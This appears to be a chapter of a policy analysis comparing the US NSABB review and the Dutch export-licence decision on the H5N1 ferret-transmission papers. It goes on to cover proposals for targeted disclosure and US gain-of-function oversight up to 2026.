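### The first review

The board had faced a similar question in 2005, when the US government asked it about two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 Spanish flu. Its members agreed that *Nature* and *Science* should publish them, as Enemark recounts.

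Accounts of how the H5N1 manuscripts reached the board differ slightly. According to Enemark, the editors of *Science* sent Fouchier's manuscript to the NIH, which passed it to the board in October 2011. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) starts with the White House's National Security Staff, who saw both manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which oversees the NIH. Both accounts may be true. The board then spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed meetings and talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka.

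In December, all 23 board members voted to recommend redacted publication, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). They thought full publication could do serious harm, which outweighed the benefits. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes their particular fear that someone would use the knowledge to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918.

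The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. It also asked the authors to say more about the purpose of the work and their safety precautions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the board urged the government to quickly set up a secure way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

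The health department adopted the advice and sent it to the authors and editors. They agreed to it, but the compromise depended on a system for distributing the details, which did not yet exist. The editors of *Science* first wanted a "written, transparent plan" for supplying the details to every responsible scientist who asked. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, likewise insisted that flu researchers needed the full analysis.

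### The WHO meeting and the reversal

The WHO held its meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 at the request of the Dutch and American governments. The participants, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, preferred full publication on public health grounds. Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the participants saw no added value in a redacted text.

The participants supported full publication on two conditions. Someone first had to draw up a plan for explaining the studies to the public, and someone had to review the safety and security aspects of the new knowledge. The participants also wanted the pause in research to continue until experts had re-examined the laboratory requirements. No security specialists attended, so the meeting showed that health experts wanted the details published but could not establish that publishing them was safe.

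The group's main objection to redaction was practical. It had considered giving the details only to approved recipients, but found obstacles in international agreements and national laws. One such agreement was the WHO's 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share virus samples and receive benefits from the research done with them. A country that had supplied H5N1 samples might stop doing so if it could not read the results.

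At first the US health department stood by the December advice. The NIH then asked both authors for revised manuscripts that included information from the Geneva discussions, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It heard the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments and received a classified security briefing. This time it voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

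The board's majority concluded that the data posed no immediate threat to public health or national security and might improve surveillance. It also argued that preparing for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely. The minority answered that existing surveillance was too poor to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that Fouchier's revised paper still contained information that someone could misuse in the near term.

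The board did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had failed partly because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". That can't be the whole explanation, because the problem applied equally to both papers and the votes on them differed. Kawaoka's paper was probably easier to approve because his virus was a hybrid with the 2009 pandemic strain, it had not killed his ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it.

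One of the six dissenters wrote to the NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions, and the NIH replied by letter. His concern about the process had some basis. The NIH had paid for both studies, and its director, Francis Collins, briefed the board in March on the political problems with redaction. The head of the NIH institute that had funded the work was a non-voting member of the board. Ehrlich, a retired judge, later argued that a funding agency has a conflict of interest in such a case and should play only a limited part in the discussion. None of this shows that the NIH arranged the result, and a third of those voting still opposed it.

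### The two procedures compared

| | NSABB review | Dutch export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice only | Exporting without a licence was an offence |
| Who decided | The health department adopted the advice; authors and journals chose whether to follow it | Bleker, the state secretary |
| Who took part | Both lead authors, US agencies, security briefers; the board also heard Dutch and Japanese views | Authors, journals, the WHO, foreign officials and security specialists, at the meeting in The Hague |
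| Stage of research | Finished manuscript | Finished manuscript |
| Penalty | None | Up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 |
| Appeal | None, though the government could ask for a second review | Objection to the ministry, then the courts |
| Openness | Closed meetings; published advice and votes | Public debates in parliament; closed expert meeting; brief published reasons |
| Time | About two months to the first advice, more than five to the second | Three days from application, seven weeks from the ministers' March letter |

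The US board's advisory review took longer than the compulsory Dutch licensing procedure, but Bleker could rely on the Americans' finished review. If he had needed to decide in December, the three days he took would hardly have been enough.

Both papers went through the same American review, but only Fouchier's needed a Dutch licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about seven weeks later. The licence probably delayed Fouchier's paper by less than that, because some of the gap may reflect differences in how the two journals work.

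Neither procedure was very open. Ehrlich writes that secrecy around the American review led to leaks, mistaken press reports and criticism from people who had not read the manuscripts, and that the board's members could not reply because they had sworn confidentiality. Still, the public learned how the board had voted and why the minority disagreed. Unlike the board's members, Bleker had to answer questions in parliament, but he gave much less explanation of his final decision.

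The right of appeal was in principle an advantage of the Dutch system, but Erasmus MC litigated for three years without getting an answer about the exemption. Although the US board had no appeal procedure, it reconsidered the substance within about three months.

### Why people followed advice they could ignore

Funding gave the US government some influence. Erasmus MC's contract required it to comply with NIH policies, and a virologist who ignored the health department might reasonably worry about getting the next grant. But a researcher can find another funder. According to Murdock and Koepsell, Fouchier later said that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his work with EU money.

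The journals had more immediate power, because they could publish or wait. Many editors had agreed in 2003 to consider the weapons potential of the papers they received, when the US government was thinking about imposing its own rules. But in 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper about poisoning the milk supply with botulinum toxin, even though the health department had asked it not to.

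*Nature* also acted independently in the H5N1 case. It commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and its editors then said they would not consider redacting key details from any paper in future. The board's December advice therefore delayed publication but did not lead to a redacted paper. It is uncertain whether the journals would have printed one if the board had kept to that advice, especially as the government had not met the condition set by *Science*.

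### Why the Americans did not use export law

The United States also controls exports of dual-use technology, including dangerous pathogens. But under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should circulate freely, and if the government must restrict them, it should do so by classifying them. US export rules likewise exempt fundamental research, which is why, according to Charatsis, the Commerce Department required no licence for Kawaoka's paper.

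To qualify as fundamental research, work must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It must also be free of review before publication, except for checks on patents and confidential business information. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the government requires a security review as a condition of funding, the work no longer counts as fundamental and export controls may apply.

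Redaction could therefore make it harder for the few trusted scientists who were still meant to see the details to get them. Once the authors withheld their methods from publication, those details might no longer qualify for the exemption. An American laboratory might then need a licence to send them to a WHO partner abroad, or even to share them with a foreign colleague in the same building, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

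*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an analysis of a later experiment with horsepox virus, argues that US export controls would have "blocked" the H5N1 details from international health partners. That is too strong, since the US government can grant export licences. But it would have had to license many recipients in many countries, and Fouchier's details would also have needed a Dutch licence.

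The European exemption instead depends on the aim of the research, so withholding part of a paper does not affect whether it needs a licence.

### Licences for chosen readers

Enemark thinks that the Dutch government had too few options. As he reads the Dual-Use Regulation, it could refuse permission, which he calls censorship, or let *Science* publish everything. He proposes a "permit for targeted export", which would give the complete findings to a limited number of people:

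1. The government grants a preliminary licence to send the manuscript to a journal outside the EU, for peer review only.
2. The researcher gives the government the editor's letter confirming that the work is scientifically sound.
3. If the government consults experts and decides that publication is too risky, it invites the researcher to name people outside the EU who should have the findings for the sake of public health.
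4. The government licenses the transfer to everyone on the list and pays the direct costs.
5. It then sends the findings and the list to the UN unit in Geneva that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which passes them to the diplomats of all member states.

The proposal has a clear advantage over redaction, because the scientists who most need the work would receive all of it. Enemark also argues that it is proportionate, because it would reduce the risk and interfere less than a refusal would. Fouchier had estimated that he could share his findings with more than 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. Enemark asks why hundreds of thousands of readers of *Science* needed them too.

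The Dutch government had already done something similar for the WHO meeting in February, when Bleker licensed disclosure to nineteen named people. The regulation therefore did allow an option between refusal and full publication. Enemark would turn this improvised arrangement into a regular procedure, with peer review first and a way for the researcher to propose recipients.

The Geneva licence is also a poor test of whether Enemark's version would work, because the recipients in Geneva had to hand their information back. Enemark's recipients would keep theirs, since they would need it to do laboratory work. He admits that there might be nothing to stop them from forwarding it, and with 1,000 recipients, a leak seems likely eventually.

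His last step, telling every member of the convention about the research, creates a bigger difficulty. He wants to prevent governments from suspecting each other of secret weapons work, but telling them all would mean sending the full method to almost every government in the world, and export controls exist partly to keep such knowledge from states that might misuse it. A summary would avoid this, but some governments might then complain, as they might about redaction, that others were withholding useful science from them.

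Scientists would also lose much of the credit that comes from publishing in a famous journal. Enemark suggests that governments could give university flu researchers more job security, and that public funders could accept targeted disclosure instead of publication. Without such changes, ambitious researchers might avoid the field.

### The Dutch academy's proposal

In September 2012 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it would ask the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences how to weigh the risks of dual-use research. The academy recommended a permanent, independent committee that scientists could consult at any stage from the funding application onwards. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked at the academy, told Arms Control Law that scientists would remain primarily responsible for their work but could not be expected to understand all its political and security implications.

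The government rejected the proposal in October 2014. According to van der Bruggen, it thought the foreign ministry's export control office and the specialised Biosecurity Office already had enough expertise. The academy regretted the decision and replied that dual-use research raised questions beyond export control, and that both offices were part of the government and so not independent.

The academy had the better argument on early advice. An export office has reason to look at a project when something is about to leave the country, which is very late to discover a problem. But the American experience shows that a committee can be called independent without being independent. Ehrlich wanted to replace the NSABB with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could call its own meetings. A Dutch committee would have needed similar protection, and the government would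 still have had to decide whether its advice was binding.

### US oversight in 2026

The US government's main response to the H5N1 affair was to review research before paying for it. A policy issued in March 2012, as the NSABB was meeting, covered 15 dangerous agents and seven kinds of experimental result. The NIH checked 785 projects under this policy and classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy would have caught the H5N1 studies at the proposal stage.

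Several revisions led to a broader policy in May 2024, which covered both dual-use research of concern and pathogens that researchers had made more likely to cause a pandemic. Like its predecessors, it applied only to government-funded research. It allowed the riskiest projects to go ahead if they passed a high-level review and their expected benefits justified the risk.

In executive order 14292 of May 2025, President Trump called for stricter rules on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. The NIH suspended funding for such projects in June, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

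On 20 July 2026 the White House's science office replaced the 2024 policy with a ban on federal funding for this research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists greater transmissibility and a wider range of hosts among the results that can bring a project under the ban, if the consequences for society could be serious, so a proposal like Fouchier's would probably not get US federal funding.

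Less clear cases go to a new review body, which must confirm that a project falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would hamper work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

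The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists. The policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance specific to their own work.

Publication is still mostly up to journals, and the policy only encourages their editors to consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. The policy also leaves US export regulations unchanged, so researchers could still lose the exemption for fundamental research if an agency made security review before publication a condition of a grant.

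The NSABB still exists in law but shows little sign of activity. Its official page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, lists five voting members of a possible 25 and no meeting since 21 November 2024. The charter on the page dates from 7 April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The July 2026 policy does not mention the board, and the new review body has taken over assessing individual projects.
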